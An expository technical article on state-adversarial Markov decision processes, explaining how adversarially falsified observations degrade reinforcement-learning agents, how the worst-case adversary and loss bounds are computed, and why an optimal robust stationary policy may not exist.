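# State-adversarial Markov decision processes and the existence of optimal robust policies

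## Decision processes, policies and false observations

A state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly on observations that an adversary can falsify. The adversary can alter these observations only within set limits, and it cannot directly alter the agent's true situation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* and proved that an SA-MDP may have no fixed rule for choosing actions that is best in every situation. Ordinary decision processes always have one. Researchers have since looked for conditions under which an SA-MDP has such a rule, and for training methods that find it. The subject belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, and draws on an older theory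 of sequential decisions from operations research.

### Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. For example, suppose a car has to cross a grid of city blocks to reach a depot. The state is the block the car is on, and the actions are the four directions. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. On a slippery road, the action "north" might move the car north nine times in ten. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there, which is called the Markov property. The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives at each step, here 1 for reaching the depot and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it multiplies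 a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* works through nearly the same example. On reliable roads, a route of d steps is worth γᵈ, so the shortest route is best. With γ = 0.9, a five-step route is worth 0.59 and a ten-step route 0.35. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) also interpret γ as the probability that the journey continues after each step. The expected undiscounted total then equals the discounted total.

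A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind, a history-dependent policy, may use every past state and action as well as the present state, and it may choose at random. A stationary policy uses only the present state and applies the same rule at every step. It may still be random, for instance going north with probability 0.7 and east with probability 0.3 at a crossing. A stationary policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state. In an ordinary MDP, the agent observes its state exactly. When the observation can differ from the state, a stationary policy uses only the present observation.

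In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) points out that a history-dependent policy may need a record of everything that has happened so far, and that a random policy is hard to defend to practitioners in a field like healthcare, where the actions are treatments.

The value Vπ(s) of a policy π at state s is the expected discounted reward from starting at s and following π:

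Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s.

This value assumes that observations are true. When they may be false, it is called the clean value. The action-value Qπ(s, a) is the same quantity, except that the first action is a, regardless of what π would choose. The optimal action-value Q*(s, a) is the highest action-value that any policy can achieve, including history-dependent policies. A policy that takes an action with the highest Q* in each state is called a Bellman-optimal policy, after Richard Bellman.

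### Why one policy is best everywhere

Q* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of acting optimally afterwards. Q* appears on both sides of the equation. With finitely many states and actions, it is the only solution, and repeated substitution converges to it.

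The reason is that substituting two different guesses into the right-hand side produces new guesses that are closer together. If the largest disagreement between the original guesses, over all states and actions, is D, the new ones disagree by at most γD, because the rewards cancel, taking maxima and averages cannot enlarge the disagreement, and the factor γ shrinks it. A map with this property is called a contraction. The equation cannot have two solutions, since substitution would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* show that, for the state-value version of the equation, at most a fraction γᵏ of the initial error remains after k rounds. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 10, so a first guess of zero everywhere is wrong by at most 10, and fifty rounds reduce the error to at most about 0.05.

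This error is the largest at any state, not an average. Kaelbling and colleagues quote a similar guarantee for stopping early. If no state's value changes by more than ε in a round, the policy that acts greedily on those values falls short of the best policy by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) at any state, which is 18ε for γ = 0.9.

The equation implies an existence theorem, which Kaelbling and colleagues credit to Howard. Every finite MDP has a deterministic stationary policy whose value is the highest possible at every state at once, and any Bellman-optimal policy achieves this. Grand-Clément calls such a policy "uniformly optimal" and uses "optimal" alone for a policy that is best for one given distribution of starting states. A policy that is optimal only in this second sense can choose bad actions on blocks that the car never reaches from its usual starting points.

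In an MDP with two states, each policy can be plotted as a point in the plane, with its value at one state on the horizontal axis and its value at the other on the vertical. One point always matches or exceeds all the others on both axes, so a uniformly optimal policy exists. This is not obvious, since one might expect some policies to be best at the first state and others at the second, with a trade-off in between. *The Fundamental Theorem* describes the result as "somewhat surprising".

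The reason is that the agent can choose its action at each state separately. Suppose the car is on block s. By the Markov property, the most it can expect from the next block s′ onward, V*(s′), does not depend on the route it has taken. It can therefore pick the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V*(s′). Turning east at s removes no option at any other block. A better choice at s also cannot lower the value of any block, since it raises the value of blocks whose routes pass through s and does not affect the rest. The best choices at all the states can therefore be combined into one policy.

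The proof in *Reinforcement Learning* applies this reasoning one step at a time. The best achievable value at the start is at most this policy's expected first reward plus γV* at the next state. That is at most its first two rewards plus γ²V* at the state after, and so on until only the policy's own rewards remain. The agent therefore can't do better by using memory or randomness.

All of this assumes that the agent can tell its states apart. If two blocks can produce the same observation, a stationary policy must respond to it the same way on both, even though the correct turn on one block may be disastrous on the other.

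### How the problem arose

The SA-MDP came out of earlier experiments on game-playing neural networks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues slightly altered the images seen by networks that had been trained on four Atari games with three different algorithms. Their method shifts each pixel by at most ε, in whichever direction most weakens the network's preference for its favored action. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.001 often cut the score by half or more, although a change that small disappears when the image is converted back to ordinary 8-bit form. In Pong, the altered image made the network miss the ball, even though the ball's actual position had not changed. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) showed in five Atari games that a timed attack could be as effective as a constant one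 while altering the images a quarter as often.

The first defenses came from image classification, where the usual remedy is adversarial training, which means attacking the network while it learns. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) reported encouraging preliminary results on Pong. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) found that agents recovered when the attacks hit 20% or 40% of training frames, but not when they hit 80% or all of them. Adversarial training did badly in stronger tests. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Zhang and colleagues found that an undefended network scored 21 without attack and −21 under attack. Adversarial training on half the frames lowered the score without attack to 10.1 and did not improve the score under attack. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement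 Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) avoided this damage by leaving the action-value network undefended and defending a second network that imitates it. Defenses have improved a good deal since. In one game in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), agents that met gradually stronger attacks in training still scored 21 to 33 points under attack, while agents given plain adversarial training scored none.

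### Changed roads, noisy sensors and chosen observations

False observations are easy to confuse with two other problems that have well-developed theories. The car on its grid can face all three.

Suppose a car always knows which block it is on, but nobody knows how slippery the roads are, so the probability that "north" fails could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. A robust MDP models this uncertainty. In the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues describe the model as a game against "nature", an imaginary opponent that picks the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set to hurt the agent most. If nature can pick separately for each state and action, most of the ordinary theory still holds, including Bellman's principle and the existence of a deterministic stationary optimal policy. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular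 Ambiguity Sets* (2026) traces these results to two papers from 2005.

If one unknown affects several actions at the same state, stationary policies are still enough, but *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that they may have to be random. An example from Suilen and colleagues, adapted here as a choice between two roads, shows why. The average reward is 100 − 50x on the first road and 50 + 50x on the second, where nature sets x between 0.1 and 0.9 without seeing which road the car takes that day. If the car always takes the same road, nature can set x against that road and reduce the average reward to 55. If a fair coin toss decides the road, the average reward is 75 whatever x is.

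Now suppose that the roads behave as expected but the position reading is noisy, and one time in ten it shows a neighboring block. This is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which each observation is drawn at random with known probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. Such an agent needs memory, and it can keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each place it might be, and update it after every move by the rules of probability.

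A robot moves along a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look the same to the robot. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If the robot starts with equal belief in the three ordinary cells, moves east twice and never sees the goal, it assigns probability 0.736 to being in the last cell. Its current observation is the same as at the start, so this knowledge comes entirely from its history.

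In the SA-MDP, an opponent can show the car any block within some distance of the true one, and it picks the one that does the most harm given the car's policy. Kos and Song found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected a Pong player, while perturbations chosen to do harm succeeded at much smaller sizes; their tests used 0.001 and 0.005. A POMDP's belief update needs fixed probabilities for each observation, which the SA-MDP lacks because a change of policy changes which false reading does the most harm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that the agent does face a POMDP if the adversary is held fixed. The SA-MDP is not a two-player Markov game either, because in those games both players see the true state and the opponent's moves can change it.

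The failures of 2017 are partly due to neural networks, which can react wildly to tiny changes in an image. In the same 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues separate this problem from a weakness in the policy itself, which they isolate using a small grid with no neural network. The target gives a reward of 1, each trap gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. They computed the exact optimal policy for true observations, and it walks straight to the target. Then they let an adversary report one of the four adjacent cells instead of the agent's true cell. The same policy now repeatedly walks into a trap and never reaches the target.

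## The formal model and the strongest adversary against a fixed policy

Zhang and colleagues computed exactly which false readings would do the most harm to the grid agent by driving it into a trap. This is possible because, when the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP in which the agent is part of the environment.

### The model

Zhang and colleagues define an SA-MDP as a tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ). As in an ordinary MDP, S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, R is the reward function, p is the transition function and γ is the discount factor. The reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the next state. The new component, B, assigns each state s a perturbation set B(s), which contains the observations that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. Every observation is a member of S, so the agent always sees a possible state.

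An adversary is a function ν that picks one member ν(s) of B(s) for each state s. A single step goes like this:

1. The process is in state s, and the adversary sees s.
2. The adversary shows the agent ν(s).
3. The agent draws an action a from π(· | ν(s)).
4. The next state s′ comes from p(· | s, a), and the agent receives R(s, a, s′).

The false observation affects only the third step.

If B(s) contains only s, the model reduces to an ordinary MDP. If B(s) contains every state, the adversary can always show the same one, which makes observations useless. Most experiments use an intermediate set, containing all points whose coordinates each lie within ε of the true values. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, object that using one ε for all coordinates treats very different errors as equal. They took an agent trained on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant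 0.4 to one coordinate at a time. The average score was 3,548 without noise, 3,584 with 0.4 added to the torso's angle, and 415 with 0.4 added to the torso's angular velocity.

### Why a simple adversary is enough

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the agent's policy and is stationary, deterministic and Markovian, meaning that the observation it shows depends only on the current true state. Against a fixed stationary policy, an adversary that chose observations at random or based on the past would do no better.

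To see why, fix both the policy π and the adversary ν. Together they amount to a single ordinary policy, π∘ν, which in state s draws its action from π(· | ν(s)). Its value therefore satisfies the usual equation for the value of a policy, which is Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper:

Vπ∘ν(s) = Σ π(a | ν(s)) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γVπ∘ν(s′)]

The first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. The worst-case value Ṽπ(s) is the smallest Vπ∘ν(s) that any adversary ν can cause.

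Now keep π fixed and let the adversary choose. Lemma 1 of the same paper constructs an MDP for it. The states are the original states, but the "actions" are the observations ŝ that it can show. Showing ŝ in state s leads to s′ with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a),

which is the chance that the agent, having seen ŝ, does something that leads to s′. Whenever the agent receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r. Since the adversary's reward has to depend on s, ŝ and s′ but not on the agent's action, the lemma averages over the actions that could have produced the move:

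R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = − Σ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′) / Σ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

The division weights each action by its probability given that s′ followed.

The adversary's actions now include observations outside B(s). The lemma penalizes these with a reward C so negative that the adversary could never make up for a single violation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, an adversary that stays within B(s) loses a discounted total of at most 10, so any C below −10 suffices.

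The existence theorem for finite MDPs now applies to the adversary. It guarantees that some deterministic, stationary adversary does the most harm possible from every starting state. No other adversary can do more, even if it is random or history-dependent, so considering only deterministic, stationary adversaries loses no generality. Zhang and colleagues draw this conclusion for random adversaries and leave history-dependent ones to future work, but the theorem covers both. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for attackers that try to make an agent break safety constraints. They show that some deterministic attacker is always at least as effective as any random one.

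The argument holds only if the agent's policy is stationary. If the agent remembers past observations, the state of the adversary's MDP has to include that memory. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this extension as easy.

### Computing the worst-case value

Theorem 2 gives the equation that the worst-case value satisfies. For any guess V at the values, define a new guess LV by

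(LV)(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The worst-case value is the unique solution of V = LV, and repeatedly applying L converges to it. The equation resembles the Bellman optimality equation, but with a minimum over observations instead of a maximum over actions. The minimum can be taken separately at each state because the adversary sees the true state and can choose a different observation for each one.

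The map is a contraction, as in an ordinary MDP, and the proof needs a new step only to handle the minimum. Let V and W be two guesses that differ by at most δ at any state, and let x be the observation that minimizes the expression for W at state s. The minimum for V is at most the value of V's expression at x, so (LV)(s) − (LW)(s) is at most the difference between the two expressions at x. Both expressions use the same observation, and so the same action probabilities, so they differ by at most γδ, as before. Exchanging V and W gives the same bound in the other direction.

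For a finite SA-MDP, this leads directly to an algorithm for evaluating a policy:

1. Set V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. At a state s, go through each observation ŝ in B(s) and compute the expected reward plus γ times the expected V(s′) if the adversary shows ŝ.
3. Replace V(s) with the smallest of these numbers and record the size of the change.
4. Do the same at every other state.
5. If the largest change exceeds a chosen threshold, go through all the states again. Otherwise stop.

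The adversary's strategy is to show the agent, in each state, the observation that gives the minimum in the final round. If the largest change in that round is Δ, the remaining error is at most γΔ/(1 − γ) at any state, or 99Δ for γ = 0.99. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* notes that any standard planning algorithm finds the strongest attack in polynomial time, given the model and the policy. The paper also extends the construction to attackers that interfere elsewhere, such as with the agent's actions.

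To illustrate the algorithm, suppose a robot is looking for its charger. It can be in the cell "near", right next to the charger, or "far", one step further away. Moving toward the charger from near earns 1 and ends the run. Moving away from near leads to far, and moving away from far only bumps the robot into a wall. The robot always moves toward the charger when it observes near. When it observes far, it moves toward the charger with probability 0.8 and away with probability 0.2. Let γ = 0.9, and let the adversary show the robot either cell at any time.

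With true observations, the values are 1 at near and 0.878 at far. The first round of the algorithm gives 0.8 and 0.576, the second gives 0.904 and 0.754, and the values converge to 0.950 and 0.834. At near, the adversary does the most harm by showing far, which makes the robot hesitate. At far, the true observation is the most harmful, but the value still falls because the robot has to pass through near on its way to the charger.

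In a continuous state space, an adversary cannot try every member of B(s). But its problem is an MDP, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a good solution. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network as the adversary. Training it requires running the agent and observing the rewards, but not access to the internals of the agent's network. On two simulated walking robots, an earlier strong attack had reduced the agent's score to less than a tenth of normal. The trained adversary made the robots move backward, which gave them large negative scores.

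Such an adversary may still be weaker than the strongest one, and the value measured under it is then higher than the true worst-case value. The error can be large. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues attacked one Hopper agent in several ways with the same ε of 0.075. The agent scored 3,168 without attack and 2,915 under random perturbations. Its score fell to 1,505 under an attack that picks the observation that most changes the agent's action distribution, and to 779 under one that uses learned action-values to find observations that lead to bad actions. Testing with only random perturbations and the action-distribution attack would have made the agent look far safer than it is.

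### Bounding the loss from the policy alone

The algorithm needs a full model of the environment. Theorem 5 of the 2020 paper gives a cruder answer that depends mainly on how much the policy reacts to a false observation. It measures this by the total variation distance, which Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, define as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With finitely many actions, this equals half the sum of the differences in probability:

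D(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The distance between two action distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The distance between the robot's action distributions when it sees near and when it sees far is 0.2.

Theorem 5, as Zhang and colleagues state it, reads

max over s of [Vπ(s) − Ṽπ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)),

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

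The proof treats π and π∘ν as two ordinary policies for the same MDP, so the loss is the difference between their values. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had already bounded such differences, using a bound with two parts. The first part covers the states that the agent would have visited anyway, where false observations change its actions and so its immediate rewards. By a lemma in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), the averages of a function under two distributions differ by at most the function's range times their total variation distance. Rewards range at most from −max|R| to max|R|, so the expected reward at each such state changes by at most 2 · max|R| · D, where D is the largest distance in the theorem. The second part covers the effect of different actions leading to different states, which Achiam and colleagues'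 theorem limits to 2γ/(1 − γ)² · max|R| · D. Adding the two parts gives α · D.

For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 2 · (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. No value can exceed 100 in this case, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.005. The agent's action probabilities may then shift by no more than half a percentage point under any allowed perturbation, in any state. (Subtracting ½ from every reward leaves all differences between policies unchanged and halves max|R|, which relaxes the limit to about 0.01.)

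There is also a mistake in α. The first part of the loss can occur at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). This factor is present in the theorem of Achiam and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues left it out. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out the omission and correct the constant to

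α = 2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99 this is 20,000, hardly different from before. They call the error minor, and it is for discount factors near 1, but the original inequality can fail for smaller ones. Suppose a car earns 1 for each step it stays on the road. If it drives into a ditch, it can never get out, and it earns −1 for that step and every later one. The car always stays on the road when it observes the road, but steers into the ditch with probability 0.1 when it observes the ditch. With γ = 0.5, its value on the road is 2 without an adversary. An adversary that always shows it the ditch reduces this to 1.27, a loss of 0.73. The original bound permits a loss of at most 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, while the corrected one permits 0.8.

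Even with the right constant, the condition is restrictive for agents that have to switch between actions. Suppose that the distance between the action distributions at any two observations ε apart is at most 0.005. If an agent always goes north in one place and always goes east in another, there must then be at least 200 steps of size ε between the two places. For a deterministic policy, the distances are all 0 or 1. If the state space has no gaps, any deterministic policy that uses more than one action has a boundary at which the distance is 1, and the theorem's bound is then larger than the largest possible loss.

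The factor (1 − γ) is squared because the adversary attacks at every step. Liu and colleagues bound the extra cost of unsafe behavior caused by a single false observation. They assume that the action distribution changes by at most L per unit of perturbation. If Cₘ is the highest cost per step and p is the highest probability that any action leads to an unsafe state, the extra cost is at most 2Lε · Cₘ · [p + γ/(1 − γ)]. For γ = 0.99 and Cₘ = 1, this is at most 200Lε. The other factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is also 100, comes from repeating the attack at every step.

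Pedley and colleagues use the same idea to express the bound of Theorem 5 in terms of ε and the weights of a neural network. From the weights they compute a number that limits how fast the network's output can change with its input. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, can never increase this number, so it can never worsen the bound. Their proof still uses the uncorrected α, but this does not affect the comparison because the same constant multiplies the bound before and after pruning. In the title of their paper, they claim more than they prove, because a smaller upper bound on the loss does not imply a smaller loss. Pruning can also reduce the clean value.

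Theorem 5 mainly influenced training, leading Zhang and colleagues to penalize policies whose action distributions change a lot within B(s).

### Sharper bounds

Theorem 5 takes a maximum over states, so its bound can depend entirely on a state that the agent may almost never visit. Andam and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over the states the agent visits when its observations are true, with later visits discounted. Suppose the strongest adversary shifts the action distribution by 0.1 in states that make up 1% of these visits and has no effect elsewhere. With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, using the average lowers the bound on the loss from about 2,000 to about 20, where the highest possible return is 100.

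Another bound uses the advantage of an action, Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behavior in that state. The first term adds up the harm done by false observations in states the agent would have visited anyway. The second term accounts for the change in which states the agent visits. Its constant, 2γ · max|advantage| / (1 − γ)², is much smaller than α when a single wrong action does little lasting harm.

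The robot with its charger shows how much these refinements matter. It starts at near, where the clean value is 1.

| Estimate of the loss | Value |
|---|---|
| Theorem 5 with the original constant | 36.4 |
| Theorem 5 with the corrected constant | 40 |
| Andam and colleagues, average distance | 4 |
| Andam and colleagues, advantages | 0.80 |
| Actual loss | 0.050 |

The robot can't lose more than 1, so only the bound with advantages tells us anything, and it is still sixteen times too high.

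Chen and colleagues also give an exact formula for the loss, using an identity that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002. The loss equals the total shortfall in advantage over the states that the agent visits under attack, with later visits discounted. At near, the false observation makes the robot turn away with probability 0.2, and turning away is 0.21 worse than its usual behavior, so each visit adds 0.042 to the loss. Under attack, the robot visits near 1.19 times on average after discounting, which gives a loss of 0.050. This is the whole loss because the adversary shows the robot the true state at far.

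The visits depend on the attack, so using the formula requires already knowing the adversary one is trying to find. Andam and colleagues' bounds avoid this by using visits without attack, which one can sample by running the agent, but this makes the bounds looser. Chen and colleagues instead fix the loss that a user will accept and look for the largest perturbation sets that keep within it, with a separate limit for each coordinate and state. They too have to replace the visits under attack with visits without it, and they approximate the policy's response to small perturbations. As a result, the loss in their experiments stays only roughly within the accepted level.

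## Why no stationary policy may be best everywhere

With the worst-case value, one can compare policies state by state. Zhang and colleagues call a policy π* optimal if it satisfies

Ṽπ*(s) ≥ Ṽπ(s) for every state s and every stationary policy π.

Such a policy is an optimal robust policy. Each policy faces the adversary that lowers its value most, so the two sides of the inequality usually involve different adversaries. Apart from that, the definition is the same as for an ordinary MDP, where an optimal policy always exists and can be deterministic. Theorems 3 and 4 of the 2020 paper show that neither is guaranteed for SA-MDPs, and a single three-state example proves both theorems.

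### Three states and two actions

The agent can stay where it is (action A1) or move one step around a circle (action A2), from S1 to S2 to S3 and back to S1.

| True state | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | stay, reward 0 | go to S2, reward 1 |
| S2 | stay, reward 1 | go to S3, reward 0 |
| S3 | stay, reward 1 | go to S1, reward 0 |

So the agent should leave S1, but stay in S2 or S3 once it is there. (The version above agrees with the paper's rewards and values, but three of the six transitions printed in the paper do not.) The discount factor is 0.99, so no value can exceed 100. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

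With true observations, the Bellman-optimal policy takes A2 in S1 and A1 in S2 and S3, and its value is 100 in every state. The adversary can reduce this to 0 in every state by showing S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when it is S2 or S3. An agent that starts in S2 is then shown S1, so it takes A2 and moves to S3 for no reward. There it is shown S1 again, so it takes A2 and moves to S1. In S1 it is shown S2, so it takes A1 and stays there forever, earning nothing.

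The same attack works on any deterministic policy that uses both actions. Some observation makes the agent take A1, and another makes it take A2, so the adversary can always trigger the action that earns nothing. There are eight deterministic policies, and six of them use both actions. The other two ignore the observation:

- An agent that always takes A1 never moves. Its values at S1, S2 and S3 are 0, 100 and 100.
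- An agent that always takes A2 goes around the circle and earns 1 every third step. Its values are about 33.7, 33.0 and 33.3, depending on how soon it next leaves S1.

### Why randomizing helps

Now suppose the agent ignores its observation and tosses a fair coin between A1 and A2. In each state exactly one action earns 1, so the expected reward is 0.5 at every step and the value is 50 in every state. The adversary can't lower this, because the agent responds to every observation in the same way. The distance between the agent's action distributions in Theorem 5 is therefore 0, and so is the loss.

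At S1, the random policy has a value of 50, while the best deterministic policy has a value of 33.7. This proves Theorem 3, which states that in some SA-MDPs there is a random stationary policy that no deterministic one matches at every state.

In an ordinary MDP, randomizing between two actions gives the average of their values, and the better action is worth at least that much. The agent can therefore stop randomizing and take the better action in each state. Here it can't, because the better action is A2 in S1 and A1 elsewhere, and the agent can't reliably tell which state it is in.

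The coin helps in the three-state example for a different reason than in the earlier two-road example, where it prevented nature from setting the unknown number against the road the car would take. Here, the adversary has no influence on a policy that ignores observations, random or not. Randomizing helps because the agent has to leave S1 but should otherwise stay put. A deterministic policy that ignores observations either always stays or always moves. A random policy can usually stay and occasionally move, so it will eventually leave S1 and then spend most of its time collecting rewards in S2 and S3.

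### One number describes every candidate

Flipping a fair coin is only one of many random policies. A stationary policy in this example consists of three probabilities of taking A1, one for each observation. Zhang and colleagues plot the worst-case values for many combinations of these probabilities, but a short argument shows that one probability is enough.

Against any stationary policy π, the adversary can show S1 at every step. The agent then always takes A1 with probability p, the probability π assigns to A1 when the agent observes S1. A second policy that ignores observations and takes A1 with probability p at every step behaves exactly as π does under this attack, and no adversary can change its behavior. The worst-case value of π is at most its value under this attack, so the second policy's worst-case value is at least as high as π's at every state.

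It is therefore enough to consider policies that ignore the observation. Their values satisfy three equations:

V(S1) = p · γV(S1) + (1 − p) · [1 + γV(S2)]

V(S2) = p · [1 + γV(S2)] + (1 − p) · γV(S3)

V(S3) = p · [1 + γV(S3)] + (1 − p) · γV(S1)

Solving them for γ = 0.99 gives these worst-case values:

| p, the probability of A1 | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always A2) | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
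| 0.5 (fair coin) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.7 | 56.2 | 57.1 | 56.7 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 0.999 | 9.0 | 99.2 | 91.7 |
| 1 (always A1) | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Raising p up to about 0.90 increases the values at all three states, so p = 0.9 is better than the fair coin at every state. Above 0.90, the values at S2 and S3 keep rising but the value at S1 falls. An agent that starts in S1 takes 1/(1 − p) steps on average to leave, which is 10 steps for p = 0.9 and 100 for p = 0.99. After 100 steps, discounting has reduced a reward of 1 to 0.37.

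Adding the three equations shows that the values always sum to 100(1 + p). Raising p from 0.9 to 1 increases this total only from 190 to 200, but it reduces the value of S1 to zero. For any two different policies with p between about 0.90 and 1, including these two, each is worse than the other in at least one state.

### The proof that no policy is optimal

By Theorem 4, an SA-MDP doesn't always have an optimal stationary policy, even if random policies are allowed. If the three-state example had one, some policy that ignores observations would match its value at every state, and so would also be optimal. Let p be this policy's probability of taking A1. Starting from S2, its expected reward at the first step is p, and all later rewards together are worth at most 99, so its value is at most 99 + p. Always taking A1 gives 100 at S2, so an optimal policy needs p = 1. But then its value at S1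 is 0, whereas the fair coin gives 50, so the example has no optimal stationary policy.

Zhang and colleagues prove the theorem without reducing the policies to a single number. To get 100 at S2 and S3, the agent must always take A1 when it observes either of those states. It can then choose only what to do when it observes S1. If it ever takes A2 on observing S1, the adversary can show it S1 when the true state is S2 or S3, which lowers the agent's value at both.

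Even a small chance of taking A2 can greatly reduce the agent's value. Suppose the agent always takes A1 when it observes S2 or S3, and takes A2 with probability 0.01 when it observes S1. If it is in S1, the adversary shows it S2 and it never leaves. If it is in S2 or S3, the adversary shows it S1. Its worst-case values are 0, 74.5 and 49.7, so it has gained nothing at S1 and lost a quarter of its value at S2 and half at S3. If it took A2 with probability 0.01 whatever it observed, its values would be 42.8, 85.1 and 71.1. These are better at all three states, because making the action depend on the observation only lets the adversary control when the agent moves.

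*What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar theorem for teams of agents. In its example, two agents share a reward and each has its own adversary. There are two states and two actions. The state switches if the agents choose the same action and stays the same otherwise. They earn 1 for choosing the same action in the first state or different actions in the second. With γ = 0.99, always choosing different actions gives a discounted return of 0 from the first state and 100 from the second, while tossing fair coins gives 50 from both.

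The argument about ignoring observations works here too, since the adversaries can always show both agents the same state. If the agents ignore observations and their actions differ with probability p, adding the equations for the two states' values gives a total of 100 for every p. Among these policies, any gain at one state is therefore an equal loss at the other, and no policy of any kind has a total above 100.

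### One observation, several true states

An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy because the agent can choose its action separately at each state. In an SA-MDP, it can only choose separately for each observation. When it observes ŝ, the true state could be any s for which B(s) contains ŝ, and the agent must use the same action probabilities for all of them. In the three-state example, a higher probability p of A1 helps if the true state is S2 or S3 and hurts if it is S1. The highest worst-case values that a stationary policy can reach at S1, S2 and S3, taken one at a time, are 60.7, 100 and 100. Reaching the value at S1 requires p to be about 0.90, while reaching those at S2 and S3 requires p = 1, so no stationary policy reaches all three.

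This is also why adapting the Bellman optimality equation can't prove that an optimal policy exists. Han and colleagues consider a version for false observations. At each state, it takes the maximum over the agent's policies of the minimum over observations. They prove by a contraction argument that it has exactly one solution for each agent if the other agents and their adversaries are held fixed. But the equation maximizes at each state separately, so it can use one policy at S1 and a different one at S2. For the single agent in the three-state example, it uses "always A2" at S1 and "always A1" at S2 and S3. The solution is 100 at every state, the same as without an adversary. The agent can't achieve this, because it would have to know the true state to choose between these policies.

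A robust MDP also has an adversary, nature, but avoids this problem. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the agent in a robust MDP observes the true state, and nature interferes only with what happens after the agent acts. The agent can therefore still choose its action for each state separately.

False observations are not always harmful either. Suppose an adversary follows a fixed rule that replaces each state with a false one and never shows two states as the same. Han and colleagues prove that a game with such adversaries is equivalent to one with true observations, because the adversaries have only renamed the states. For a single agent, the problem is then an ordinary MDP, and the agent can do as well as if it saw the true states.

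Besides renaming states, the adversary in an SA-MDP can choose its rule to suit the agent's policy and can show several states as the same one. The second ability is enough to cause the trade-off in the three-state example. If a broken sensor always read S1, every policy would reduce to a single probability p, and the values would be those in the table. The agent would have no optimal stationary policy, even without an adversary.

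### What the theorem does not say

Some state-adversarial MDPs have no optimal policy (Theorem 4), but others do. Suppose the adversary in the three-state example could show S2 as S3 and S3 as S2, but had to report S1 truthfully. The Bellman-optimal policy takes A1 in both S2 and S3, so confusing them would not change its actions. Its worst-case value would be 100 in every state, making it an optimal robust policy that is deterministic and stationary.

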